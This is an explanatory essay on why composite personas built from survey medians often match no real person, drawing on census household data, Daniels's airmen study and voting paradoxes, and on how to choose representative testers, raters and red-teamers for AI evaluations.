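# Typical personas built from survey averages, and how to choose representative people for AI evaluation and red-teaming

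## The "average American" and the people chosen to test AI

A composite persona is a fictional person built from statistics. Its creator takes the most common answer or the middle value for each question in a census or survey (age, sex, schooling, income, marital status) and presents the results as one individual. Journalists use the device to describe the "average American". People who test AI can do much the same when they use a list of population averages to decide whose requests to imitate or whom to recruit. In both cases, every figure may be accurate even though few or no real people match all of them.

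The Saturday Evening Post's 2021 article *Who, Exactly, Is the 'Average American'?* describes Jessica, a 32-year-old white woman with German ancestors who lives in California with her husband and two-year-old son. She has taken some college courses, works in healthcare, earns $47,000 a year and drives a 12-year-old Toyota Camry. Her name also comes from statistics, since Jessica was the most popular girl's name in 1989, the year she was born.

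The magazine concedes that Jessica is "only a collection of the characteristics found in the greatest frequency" and that Jessicas do not outnumber non-Jessicas. According to a note at the bottom of the piece, the magazine used figures for millennial women (born roughly in the 1980s and early 1990s) where it could find them, then figures for millennials of both sexes, and figures for the whole population only when it had neither. That order is sensible, since a number for women of her age is more likely to fit her other traits than a national one. But Jessica's traits still come from three different groups of people, and a reader can't tell which trait came from which group.

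The same problem is easier to see in a single city. Goethe-Institut's *Meet Jessica, the Average American*, an article from the German cultural institute, includes a composite resident of Washington, D.C. called Ashley, who is 34, Black and female, with a master's degree and an income of about $105,000. Each trait is based on a citywide figure. Slightly more residents are Black than white, 53% are women, the average age is 34 and the mean income is just over $105,000. But the combination is unusual. By the article's own figures, Black residents have a median income of between $36,000 and $40,000, roughly a third of the white median, and are about a quarter as likely as white residents to hold a graduate degree. Ashley combines the city's most common race with an average income that comes largely from other residents. The article acknowledges that she is "not representative of its Black or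 female residents", who together make up most of the city's population.

Christopher, the article's composite for Mississippi, has the same defect. He is a white single father because nearly half the state's children live with a single parent and the average man there is white, but the parent in those homes is usually a Black mother.

Goethe-Institut also offers a national composite, again named Jessica. She is 38, has 1.7 children, owns a home, earns $67,521 without a college degree and has a net worth of $122,000. She also receives about $20,000 a year from Social Security, the federal pension programme, which the article notes makes no sense at her age. The earlier Jessica, also meant to be the average American woman, rents, earns some $20,000 less and has a net worth of about $8,000, roughly a fifteenth as much. The two probably differ because their figures cover different age groups.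 The magazine preferred numbers for millennials, who have had less time to save, while the second Jessica's Social Security income suggests that her data included retired people.

### Is there a typical household?

Who lives together in a home is easier to measure than wealth or opinions. International Business Times' *Census Bureau Finds Three in 10 U.S. Households Now Consist of One* (2026) reports the newest estimates, which the U.S. Census Bureau released on November 17, 2026. About 40.5 million Americans live alone, and one-person households make up 30% of all households, up from 21% in 1976.

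A full breakdown can be calculated by multiplication and subtraction from slightly older numbers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on America’s Families and Living Arrangements* (2025), married couples made up 47% of households in 2025, and about 37% of those couples had their own children under 18 at home. Among all families, with or without a married couple, 39% had such children. A family here means a householder (the person who owns or rents the home) living with at least one relative. About 64% of households were families in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Households are Family Households*.

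| Type of household | Share of US households, 2025 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Married couple, no own children under 18 at home | about 30% | 63% of 47% |
| One person living alone | 29% | published directly |
| Married couple with own children under 18 | about 17% | 37% of 47% |
| Own children under 18, no married couple (mostly single parents) | about 8% | 39% of 64%, less the row above |
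| Everyone else: housemates, unmarried couples without children, adult siblings and so on | about 16% | what remains |

No row in the table is close to 50%. The top two rows are too close to rank, because rounding in the published percentages could swap them, and the share living alone has since risen by one percentage point. The rows for parents have probably changed very little, since 38% of families had their own children under 18 at home in 2026, one percentage point less than the year before (McFall, 2026, *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years*).

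A composite household can be built the way the magazine built Jessica, by taking the majority answer to one question at a time. Of American households, 53% don't contain a married couple, about 75% don't contain the householder's own children under 18, and 71% have more than one person. The "typical" household is therefore two or more people with no married couple and no children, which is the catch-all category in the bottom row of the table. About one household in six fits that description, which makes it the fourth most common of the five types.

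The same pattern appears in counts from the 2000 census, so it isn't caused by rough percentages. *Examining American Household Composition* (Hobbs, 2005) tabulated those counts for each combination of household members. A spouse of the householder was present in 51.7% of households, a natural child in 40.6%, and each other kind of relative or housemate in fewer than 6%. Taking the majority answer each time gives a couple living by themselves. That arrangement was common, at 21.2% of households, but it ranked third, behind living alone (25.8%) and a couple with a natural child (22.4%).

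Which household type is most common also depends on how a child is defined. *America's Families and Living Arrangements* (Fields and Casper, 2001), another Census Bureau report, found that the largest type in March 2000 was married couples without children, at 28.7%. It counted only never-married children under 18, so a couple with a 25-year-old son at home was classified as childless. Hobbs counted sons and daughters of any age and found a different type to be the most common that year.

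No household type made up a majority in any of the selected census years from 1940 to 2010 that the Population Reference Bureau (2012) tabulated. The highest share was 44.3%, for married couples with children in 1960. Vespa, Lewis and Kreider (2013) wrote in *America's Families and Living Arrangements* that it is difficult to speak of "one predominant living arrangement" in the United States. They attributed this to change over time and differences between regions, though no single arrangement covered most households in 1960 either.

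### The terms, worked on ten people

The vocabulary for all this is small, and ten invented people are enough to show it.

| Person | Age | University degree | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | yes | English |
| B | 26 | no | other |
| C | 31 | yes | English |
| D | 37 | yes | other |
| E | 41 | no | English |
| F | 45 | no | English |
| G | 52 | yes | other |
| H | 58 | yes | English |
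| I | 64 | no | English |
| J | 71 | yes | other |

Each column after the first records an *attribute*, one fact about a person. The *marginal* of an attribute is its distribution taken alone. For education it is six with a degree and four without; for language it is six and four again. (The name comes from the habit of writing such totals in the margins of a table.)

The *median* is the middle value when all the values are sorted. With ten people it falls halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so here the median age is 43. The *mode* is the most common value, which here is "yes" for a degree and "English" for language. The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of people, and it can be a value nobody has. WBIW's *New U.S. Census Bureau data highlights 2026 trends in American household* (2026) puts the mean US household at 2.5 people. The mean is also sensitive to extreme values. Goethe-Institut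 cites a Census Bureau working paper in which the median net worth of Washington residents was $52,201 and the mean was over $11 million, presumably because a few enormous fortunes pulled it up. This is one reason people building profiles tend to prefer medians for money.

A *cell* is one combination of values, such as "aged 35 to 54, degree, first language other than English", which includes D and G. With three age groups (under 35, 35 to 54, 55 and over), two levels of education and two of language, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. The *joint distribution* lists every cell with the share of people in it. Adding up cells gives the marginals, but the marginals don't determine the joint distribution. If D and E traded first languages, for example, the joint distribution would change and the marginals would stay the same.

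The *composite persona* of these ten people is a 43-year-old graduate whose first language is English. Nobody in the table is exactly 43, but four people are between 35 and 54. Of these, D and G have degrees but a different first language, while E and F have English as their first language but no degree. Even with this wider age range, the composite's *prevalence*, the share of the population that matches the whole profile, is zero.

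Real joint distributions are far larger. Hobbs worked with 20 possible relationships to the householder, each either present in a home or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, combinations. The census did not allow a spouse and an unmarried partner in the same household, which rules out a quarter of them and leaves about 786,000. Only 24,722 occurred, and the 20 most common covered 92% of all households. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a test population, because it shows that a joint distribution can have many possible combinations and still have most of its people in a few of them. The remaining 8%, however, came to 8.7 million households, spread over 24,702 combinations.

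### Where people enter an AI test

An AI evaluation tests a model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Evaluators give the model requests or tasks, score its responses, and use the scores to draw conclusions about how it will behave in use. In red-teaming, the adversarial part of this work, people look for ways to make the model fail or cause harm, for instance by prompting it to give dangerous instructions. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

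Evaluators testing a medical chatbot need questions that resemble what patients actually type. They may collect questions from real patients, write them as imagined patients would, or have another model play a crowd of invented users, known as synthetic personas. With any of these methods, they are deciding who the chatbot's users are.

A *rater* then judges each answer, marking it as, say, safe or unsafe, helpful or useless. Who does the rating may hardly matter for plain questions of fact, but it can matter a good deal when judging whether a remark is insulting or a piece of advice is condescending, because two honest raters with different lives may disagree.

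*Red-teamers* are the people who attack the AI system to find its failures. The failures they find depend on what they think to try, which depends on the languages they speak, the jobs they have held and the kinds of harm they have seen up close. A team of young English-speaking software engineers will find the failures that people with that background think to test for, and can miss others.

In all three places, the easy way to choose people is one attribute at a time, for example by making half of them women, a third over 55, and four in ten without a degree. The resulting group can match the census on every attribute and still have the wrong share of people with a given combination, such as women over 55 without a degree. This may mislead when the model's behaviour or the rater's judgement depends on such combinations.

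A made-up example shows how much that "when" matters. Suppose the ten people in the table use the medical chatbot, and it gives a harmful answer 5% of the time to most of them but 40% of the time to anyone who has neither a degree nor English as a first language. Only B fits that description, so the true average is 8.5%. An evaluator then recruits a new panel of ten with the correct marginals, including four people without a degree and four whose first language isn't English. Anywhere from zero to four people could be in both groups. The measured rate would be 5% with none and 19% with four, even though both panels have the correct marginals.

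Matching the marginals is enough if the effect of each attribute is the same whatever the value of the other. Suppose the harmful-answer rate starts at 5%, rises by 10 points for lacking a degree, and rises by another 10 points for having another first language. Statisticians call effects like these *additive*. The first version had an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one attribute depended on the value of the other. With additive effects, the panel's average is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13% however the two attributes overlap, so a panel that matches the marginals gives the right average. The evaluator can't tell from the marginals alone which version is true.

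## Why a profile of medians can describe no one

Correct marginals don't determine how many people match a whole profile, but they do limit the number, and the limits take only a little arithmetic. Suppose a team testing a chatbot writes a persona with six attributes, each of which is true of 60% of the chatbot's users. The simplest assumption is that the attributes are *independent*, so that people who have one of them are no more and no less likely than anyone else to have the next. Each added attribute then keeps 60% of the people who have matched so far. Of 1,000 users, 600 match the first attribute, 360 match the first two, 216 match three, and after that the count falls to 130, 78 and 47. Prevalence under independence is simply the product of the shares:

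prevalence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here k is the number of attributes, and p₁ to pₖ are the shares of people who have each one. If 60% of people have each of six independent attributes, then 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, have all six.

That group is small but not empty. If the six attributes are independent, it is also the largest group, since changing any one attribute to its opposite lowers the prevalence to 3.1%. The persona therefore describes the most common kind of user but still doesn't match 95% of users. For a persona to match no one, it would need either more attributes or attributes that depend on one another.

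### How much the overlap matters

Real attributes depend on one another. For example, age is related to education, and education to income. If we don't know how the attributes are related, we can only work out the two extremes.

The upper limit is the smallest of the shares, because a person who matches the whole profile also matches its rarest attribute. In the example that is 60%, which happens if the same people have all six attributes. For the lower limit it helps to count the people each attribute rules out. Each one rules out 40% of users, and six times 40% is 240%, which is more than enough to rule out everybody if the exclusions fall on different people. So the lower limit is zero. In symbols:

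max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ prevalence ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet inequalities, after Maurice Fréchet. They can't be tightened without more information, because each one is the true value in some possible population. A persona built from six accurate figures of 60% could therefore describe most users or none of them.

| Share of people with each attribute | Number of attributes | Lowest possible prevalence | Prevalence if independent | Highest possible prevalence |
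|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 60% | 3 | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| 60% | 6 | 0% | 4.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

If more than half of a population has one attribute and more than half has another, somebody must have both. With three attributes, somebody is guaranteed to have all of them only if the shares average more than two thirds. The average must be more than 83% for six attributes and more than 90% for ten, and few interesting facts about people are that common.

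The "typical" American household of the previous section shows how multiplying shares can mislead when attributes are related. Multiplying the published shares for no married couple, no children and more than one person (53%, 75% and 71%) gives 28%, which overstates the true figure of about 16% by about three quarters. Most households with neither a married couple nor children consist of one person living alone, so requiring more than one person removes most of them, whereas multiplying the shares assumes it removes only 29%.

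### A median outside the data

Suppose a clinic has three patients, one with asthma, one with diabetes and one with epilepsy. If 1 means a patient has an illness and 0 means they don't, their records are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three don't have asthma, so the median for asthma is 0, and the same is true for diabetes and epilepsy. The composite patient built from these medians has the record (0, 0, 0), with none of the illnesses, even though every real patient has one.

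It's tempting to think of such a composite as a blend of the real people, but it isn't even that. Plotted in three dimensions, the patients are the corners of a triangle, and any blend of them lies somewhere on it. The mean, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), is at the centre. The composite of medians sits off the triangle altogether, about 0.58 units away from its nearest point. (The mean has its own problem, of course, since nobody has a third of epilepsy.)

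The composite is closer to the three patients overall than any one of them is. It differs from each patient on one item, for a total of three mismatches, while each real patient differs from each of the other two on two items, for a total of four. In general, if the distance between two people is the sum of their differences on each attribute, no profile has a smaller total distance to the population than the one built from medians. Such a profile may match no one, and whether it is good enough for a test depends on what the test is for.

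The composite also depends on how a survey asks its questions. The clinic's composite patient was healthy only because the clinic recorded illness as three yes/no items. If it had recorded illness as one attribute with three possible values, those values would have tied for most common. Surveys create the same problem when they ask people to tick every item on a list that applies. If no item reaches 50%, the composite respondent ticks nothing, even if every real respondent ticked something.

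### Quetelet's average man and Cournot's triangles

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) traces composite people to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer turned statistician, whose "average man" of 1835 combined the averages of all human characteristics, physical and moral. Quetelet took the method from astronomy, where repeated measurements of a star's position differ slightly and averaging them makes sense because the star has only one position. He applied the same method to many different people and regarded the result as an ideal, so departures from it looked like errors.

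Quetelet wasn't always clear about which average he had in mind. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) notes that he sometimes meant the arithmetic mean and sometimes the median.

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot raised a more basic objection in 1843, using right triangles. If you average each side across several right triangles, the three averages generally don't make a right triangle. For example, averaging a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides 5, 12 and 13 gives sides of 4, 8 and 9. In a right triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, but 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. The averaged longest side is always too long unless all the triangles have the same shape.

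Cournot thought the same would happen with bodies, because the average sizes of an animal's organs might well be incompatible with each other or with the animal staying alive. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) reports that he concluded the average man was physiologically impossible.

A profile of averages can also describe someone who could not exist, unlike the healthy person in the clinic example, who could exist but was not among the patients. In the same way, no triangle with sides 4, 8 and 9 can have a right angle. This can happen when one attribute is calculated from others. Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Suppose one person is 1.60 m tall and weighs 51.2 kg, for an index of 20, and another is 1.80 m tall and weighs 97.2 kg, for an index of 30. Their average height is 1.70 m, their average weight is 74.2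 kg and their average index is 25. But anyone with that height and weight has an index of 25.7, so no one can match all three averages.

The same can happen to a survey persona that lists household income, household size and income per person. Anyone building one should leave out attributes that follow from others and calculate them at the end.

Critics kept mocking the average man for decades. In an 1888 passage that the *Historical Essay* quotes, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand described him eating a healthy soldier's average ration for thirty-eight years and then dying of an average disease. The *Historical Essay* allows that he is still useful as an average producer and consumer. That seems right, because one can calculate how much bread a country needs by multiplying the average person's bread by the population, whether or not that person's other attributes fit together. In 1949 Fréchet,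 after whom the inequalities above are named, proposed replacing the average man with a closely related "typical" man.

### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

The Air Force measured 4,063 of its flying personnel in 1950. For *The "Average Man"?*, Air Force lieutenant Daniels (1952) picked ten of the more than 130 measurements and counted how many men were roughly average on all ten.

"Roughly average" meant within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell-shaped curve about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Mean height was 175.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 6.2 cm, and the average band ran from just under 174 cm to just under 178 cm. Daniels had to set the limits to whole centimetres, which made most bands slightly wider than planned. On most measurements, about a quarter of the men or slightly more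 counted as average. The exception was the neck, which varies so little that a two-centimetre band included 42% of the men.

Daniels then applied the measurements one after another, each time keeping only the men who were still average. The last column of the table, calculated from Daniels's counts, shows how many men would have remained if the ten measurements had been independent.

| Measurement added | Men in the average band on this measurement alone | Men remaining | Men expected to remain if independent |
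|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

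The product rule gives the right general shape but badly underestimates the numbers. It predicts 6 men after five measurements, when there were actually 28, and 0.05 men after nine, when there were actually 2.

This is because body measurements are correlated. Tall men tend to have long arms and legs, so a man of average height is more likely than other men to have arms of average length. Of all the men, 31% had an average sleeve length, compared with 47% of those with an average height and chest. Of the men who were average in all three, 51% also had an average crotch height, compared with 27% of the whole group.

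At each measurement from the third to the eighth, between 38% and 51% of the remaining men stayed in the group. Because the measurements were correlated, each one removed about half of the men instead of about three quarters. Halving a group ten times still leaves only about one person in a thousand.

Only a very strong correlation between traits makes people who are near average on all of them much more common than the product rule predicts. On the correlation scale, 0 means that two measurements have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that one determines the other exactly. Suppose arm length has a correlation of 0.9 with height, which is very high for anything about people, and both follow a bell curve. Among men of exactly average height, the spread of arm length is then √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the spread among all men. Only about 51% of those men have arms within 0.3 standard deviations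 of the mean for all men, compared with 24% if there were no correlation. Survey answers about income, education and opinions are usually much less closely correlated than body measurements, so the share of people near average on all of them should be closer to what the product rule predicts.

The final count of zero probably deserves little weight. Two men remained before the last measurement. If it had kept half of them, as earlier ones did, the result would have been one average man instead of none. A count of zero among 4,063 is also statistically compatible with a true prevalence as high as about one in 1,400. Daniels wrote both that the average man "doesn't exist" and that he is "a very rare specimen", and the data support the second description better. The two men who came closest weren't very average either. Daniels examined 100 measurements of one of them and found 38 outside the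 middle 40% of the population, mostly on the small side. The other man's results were similar.

### What the retellings get wrong

This study is best known as a story about cockpits. The podcast 99% Invisible presents it as part of the Air Force's response to a mysteriously high death rate and calls the ten measurements "critical". *What Do We Lose by Measuring Average in Education* (Rose, 2016), an excerpt from a popular book about averages, credits Daniels with the "radical idea" of adjustable cockpits.

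Daniels chose the ten measurements because they were useful for designing clothes. He does not discuss crashes in his note, and he mentions cockpits only to say that measurements for cockpit layout or seat design would have given much the same result, without giving a count for those. Fighter planes already had seats that slid up and down by 1946, before he wrote the note. The arithmetic is still sound and applies equally to clothes and cockpits, but the study is poor evidence that designing for the average was killing pilots.

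A more serious mistake, which also circulates online, is the claim that no pilot came within 15% of the average on all ten measurements. For height, 15% either way would run from about 149 cm to 202 cm, which includes practically every man in the Air Force. Daniels's actual band for height was a little over 1% either way. If the measurements follow a bell curve with the means and standard deviations Daniels published, a 15% band would exclude about 11% of the men on waist, 5% on thigh, 4% on crotch length, 3% on hips, 2% on chest and less than 1% on each of the rest. These add up to about 25%, so by the lower limit from earlier in this section, at least three quarters of the men would have been "average" on everything, however the measurements are correlated.

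The share of people who match a profile depends as much on the range allowed for each attribute as on the number of attributes. Personas "aged 43" and "aged 35 to 54" can be based on the same median age but match very different shares of people. A claim that nobody matches a profile therefore means little unless readers know how close a match had to be.

Even wide ranges can exclude most people when several are combined. Daniels noted that heights from 5 feet 5 inches to 6 feet 1 inch covered 90% of the men. If all ten measurements had ranges that each covered 90%, and the measurements were independent, only 35% of the men would fall within all ten ranges. Daniels seems to have been aware of this. The note offers custom calculations for designers who need to consider several dimensions at once, because each combination "is a separate problem in itself". Someone who recruits testers from the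 middle 90% on age, income, education and seven other attributes may likewise leave out most of the population.

### Why the middle is so empty

It seems odd that almost no one is near the average on every measurement at once, because when a measurement follows a bell curve, more people are near its average than near any other value. For example, more men are within a centimetre of the mean height than within a centimetre of any other height.

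Each person can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each measurement and the standard deviation as the unit of length. People are most densely concentrated at the average, but with many measurements the region close to it is a tiny part of the space, and few people are in it. With one measurement, 68% of people are within one unit of the average. With two independent measurements, 39% are. With ten, only about one person in 5,800 is, and nine people in ten are between 2.0 and 4.3 units away. A case study from Stan, a statistical programming project, demonstrates this with simulated points, which gather in a thin shell that moves farther from the centre as dimensions are added.

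So it is normal to be unusual in some way. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) uses simulated data and a Dutch survey of political views to argue that methods for spotting outliers should also flag anyone who is too close to the average on everything. By that standard, a composite persona is an outlier, and an analyst who found one among real survey responses might reasonably suspect that someone had made it up.

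### When the composite belongs to neither camp

In the airmen's data, a man in the middle on one measurement was more likely to be in the middle on the next, and this correlation made the composite more likely to match a real man. Correlation between opinions often doesn't help in this way, because people who agree on one question tend to agree on others and form camps. A composite can then take half its views from one camp and half from another.

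Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour studied this with ballots in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998). An election, like a composite, settles each question separately. Their best-known example uses about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. In the county, 11 propositions won a majority and 17 lost, but no voter chose the winning side on all 28.

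The result is striking, but it is weak evidence. Twenty-eight yes/no questions have 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible sets of answers, so more than 99% of them had to go unused. Brams and colleagues themselves say the result "is no great surprise". Abstentions made it even less surprising, because between 7% and 16% of voters skipped any given proposition, and skipping even one ruled a voter out.

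The ballots did cluster, but none of the clusters was at the winning combination. About 1.75% of voters abstained on everything and 1.72% voted no on everything, more than 30,000 people in each group. The exact recommendations of the *Los Angeles Times* were the fifth most common set of answers, at 0.29%.

Three of the propositions, all environmental bond measures, are a better example because they allow only eight combinations of votes, and there were easily enough voters to fill all of them. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, but fewer than 6% of voters chose it, and it ranked fifth of the eight. Another 26% voted yes on all three, and 25% voted no on all three. If every voter had tossed a coin for each measure, 12.5% would have chosen the winning combination. The votes were correlated here too, but the correlation made the winning combination rarer. Someone who used the results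 to construct a "typical voter" on environmental spending would have invented a person who liked two of the bonds and disliked the third, while just over half of the voters voted the same way on all three.

A milder version of the problem can occur with just two questions, when few people hold the majority position on both. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% supported only the trade agreement, 32% only the budget and 14% neither. Most Democrats and no Republicans voted for the budget, while most Republicans and a minority of Democrats voted for NAFTA.

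The composite can also match no one at all. In an invented example from Brams and colleagues, recast here as a survey, eleven people answer four yes/no questions. Eight of them say yes to three questions and no to one, with two of the eight saying no to each question. The other three say no to everything. Yes wins every question by 6 to 5, so the composite is yes on all four. Nobody gave that set of answers, and the most common set was no on all four.

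This kind of reversal can happen only if the yes votes come from people who nearly match the composite, since few or none come from people who match it fully, and if their mismatches are spread fairly evenly over the questions. With three yes/no questions, the composite can be the least common combination only if each of the three ways of nearly matching it has more people than the opposite set of answers.

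Sometimes the composite is the most common combination. In 1976 American voters elected a Democratic president, Senate and House. Brams and colleagues sorted the congressional districts with a Senate race that year by which party won each office, and found that Democrats had won all three in 41% of them, twice as many as for any other combination. Four years later the national result was a Republican president and Senate with a Democratic House, but that combination came fourth, with 14% of districts. These figures count districts rather than voters, and grouping voters this way probably hides many mixed ballots. No one could have told from the national results alone which year's composite was worth using.

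### Ten thousand random personas

Product designers have long used personas, and some have checked whether the people described exist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information* (Chapman, Love and colleagues, 2008) starts from a published persona called Kathleen, who is 33, lives in Seattle, stays at home with two children and drives them to school in a Volvo. The paper treats such a description as a list of claims joined by "and". Researchers can then replace exact values with ranges, so that 33 becomes "31 to 40", and count how many survey respondents fit the whole list.

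They did this with six market research surveys. Five covered computer users, four in the United States and one in France, and the sixth covered American IT administrators. The smallest had 268 respondents and the largest 10,307. For each survey, a program generated 10,000 random profiles with 2 to 11 attributes. It picked some questions at random, then picked an answer to each, with common answers more likely than rare ones. Then it counted the respondents who matched each one.

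Prevalence fell quickly as the number of attributes grew. To avoid judging the method by its worst profiles, Chapman and colleagues looked at the 99th percentile of prevalence. In five of the six surveys, all but the one of IT administrators, even a profile at that percentile matched nobody once it had nine or more attributes. In those five surveys, at most about ten of the 1,000 profiles at each of those lengths matched anyone.

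Some of those zeros reflect small samples. A profile that fits one person in a thousand will usually fit none of the 268 people in the French survey, though it would fit tens of thousands in France. But the survey with 10,307 respondents was also one of the five with no matches, and a single match there would have meant a prevalence of only 0.01%.

Chapman and colleagues also compared the counts with a version of the product rule. They assumed independence and treated every answer to a question as equally likely, which is cruder than using the real shares. After they adjusted for the numbers' lopsided distribution, the formula's predictions correlated with the observed prevalence in the real surveys at between 0.39 and 0.71. That's accurate enough to show that long profiles are rare, but not to estimate how rare a particular one is.

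A composite has an advantage over these random profiles because it takes the most common answer every time, while the program sometimes picked a less common one. With nine independent yes/no attributes split 60 to 40, the composite would match 1.0% of people and a randomly drawn profile would match 0.28% on average. Looking at the 99th percentile offsets some of this advantage, since the random profiles that match the most people presumably have mostly common answers. Still, the study doesn't measure how many people match a profile of majorities, and it notes that a deliberately designed persona might match more people than its random ones did.

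They suggest comparing real personas with the random profiles. A team with the *microdata*, the survey's person-by-person records, can count how many respondents match its persona, generate a few thousand random profiles with the same number of attributes, and see where the persona ranks by number of matches. A persona that matches fewer people than the median random profile describes the population worse than guesswork. With nine attributes, though, the median random profile will often match nobody, and then the persona's count is more informative than its rank.

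## Deciding what the test population is for

A persona that matches no real person can ruin some projects and be harmless in others, depending on its purpose. A team has to decide what its invented or recruited people are for before it considers prevalence. They might help colleagues talk about users, show how often something happens, reveal failures, or give people affected by a system a say in it, and each purpose calls for a different set of people.

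In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's users fall into 40 cells. One cell holds 0.5% of users, and they get a harmful answer every time. Nobody else ever does, so the true rate of harm is 0.5%. The team has money for 200 test conversations.

If the team picks 200 users at random, it should expect one from the affected cell, but it has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of getting none and reporting no harm. If it picks five users from every cell, it is certain to find the problem, but five of the 200 conversations then go wrong, and that 2.5% is five times the true rate. If the team knows what share of users each cell holds, it can correct the overall rate by multiplying each cell's rate by its share and adding up the results, but it can't correct a random sample that missed the cell this way.

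| Purpose | A good population for it | Must its proportions match the target population? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about users within a team | A few believable people whom everyone remembers | No |
| Estimating how often something happens | People who stand for known shares of the target population | Yes, directly or after weighting |
| Finding failures | People who cover the combinations that might matter, and people who are good at finding faults | No |
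| Giving affected people a say | Members of every affected group, with some power over the outcome | Not necessarily |

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how a change in the task of American crop reporters made them unsuitable for it. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in each town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The department valued these reporters because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the reporters began to describe only their own farms. Being exceptional then became a defect, because an exceptional farmer's yield is a poor guide to everyone else's. The eventual solution was random sampling.

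Red-teamers resemble the early crop reporters, because a team wants them for what they know and notice. The team would repeat the Department's mistake if it published the share of their attacks that succeeded as a measure of the public's risk.

Proportional selection can also work against small groups when the purpose is to give people a say. A group that makes up 5% of those affected gets one seat on a panel of 20, and the other 19 members can outvote it every time. Chasalow and Levy point out that "representative" participation can mean a variety of perspectives, seats in proportion to numbers, or extra seats for long-ignored groups. A group's best advocate is sometimes someone outside it, such as a lawyer who works with the group. Chasalow and Levy also warn that a company can use a well-balanced panel to make its decisions look legitimate while giving the members no influence over them.

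### What "representative" can mean

People who run any of these projects are likely to call their population representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on the word in 1979 and 1980, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses they found. Two of these uses carry little information by themselves. A writer may use "representative" only to praise the data, or as a placeholder for a sampling method described later.

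The other four make real claims:

- Nothing in the selection favoured some people over others.
- The sample is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions.
- The sample is typical, or even ideal.
- The sample covers the population, with at least one member from each relevant part.

All four can apply to the invented chatbot, but they pick out different people. The random draw of 200 users favours nobody, even when it misses the affected cell. A miniature would contain exactly one person from that cell. The typical user would come from one of the larger cells and would never encounter the problem. The sample of five people from every cell provides coverage.

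Machine-learning researchers have used "representative" to describe opposite designs. Chasalow and Levy cite a proposal for "user-representative" test sets with equal numbers from every subgroup, which gives small groups a larger share of the test set than they have among users. Applying the word to the sampling method instead of the sample, as the statistician Jerzy Neyman did in 1934, avoids this conflict. A lopsided sample can still support sound estimates if the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and corrects for it.

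"Typical" is the riskiest of the meanings, because it lets researchers use their own idea of normal. For their 1929 study *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds chose Muncie, Indiana, which had few Black or foreign-born residents, conceded that this was unusual for an industrial city, and then left Muncie's Black residents out of their results.

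A perfect miniature isn't achievable either, because it would have to match the population on every combination of attributes. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures. Anyone who claims that a test population is representative should therefore say whom it represents, on which attributes, and in what sense.

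### Naming the target population

The test population for an AI product could plausibly represent at least four groups: the residents of a country, the people who use the product now, the people who will use it later, and the people who never use it but are affected by it.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, however rarely (*Americans and AI 2026*). These users differ from American residents as a whole most obviously in age (Pew Research Center, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

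| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Use one for emotional support or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| 30 to 49 | 61% | 34% | 13% |
| 50 to 64 | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | about 10% |

Dividing a group's rate by the overall rate shows how much more or less common the group is among users than among all adults. For people aged 65 and over, 23 divided by 49 is 0.47, so they are about half as common among chatbot users as among all adults. They make up roughly 220 of every 1,000 adults, which works out to about 100 of every 1,000 users, 65 of every 1,000 daily users and 45 of every 1,000 people who turn to a chatbot for emotional support. A panel that matches the census would therefore have about five times as many of them as a test of emotional-support conversations should include.

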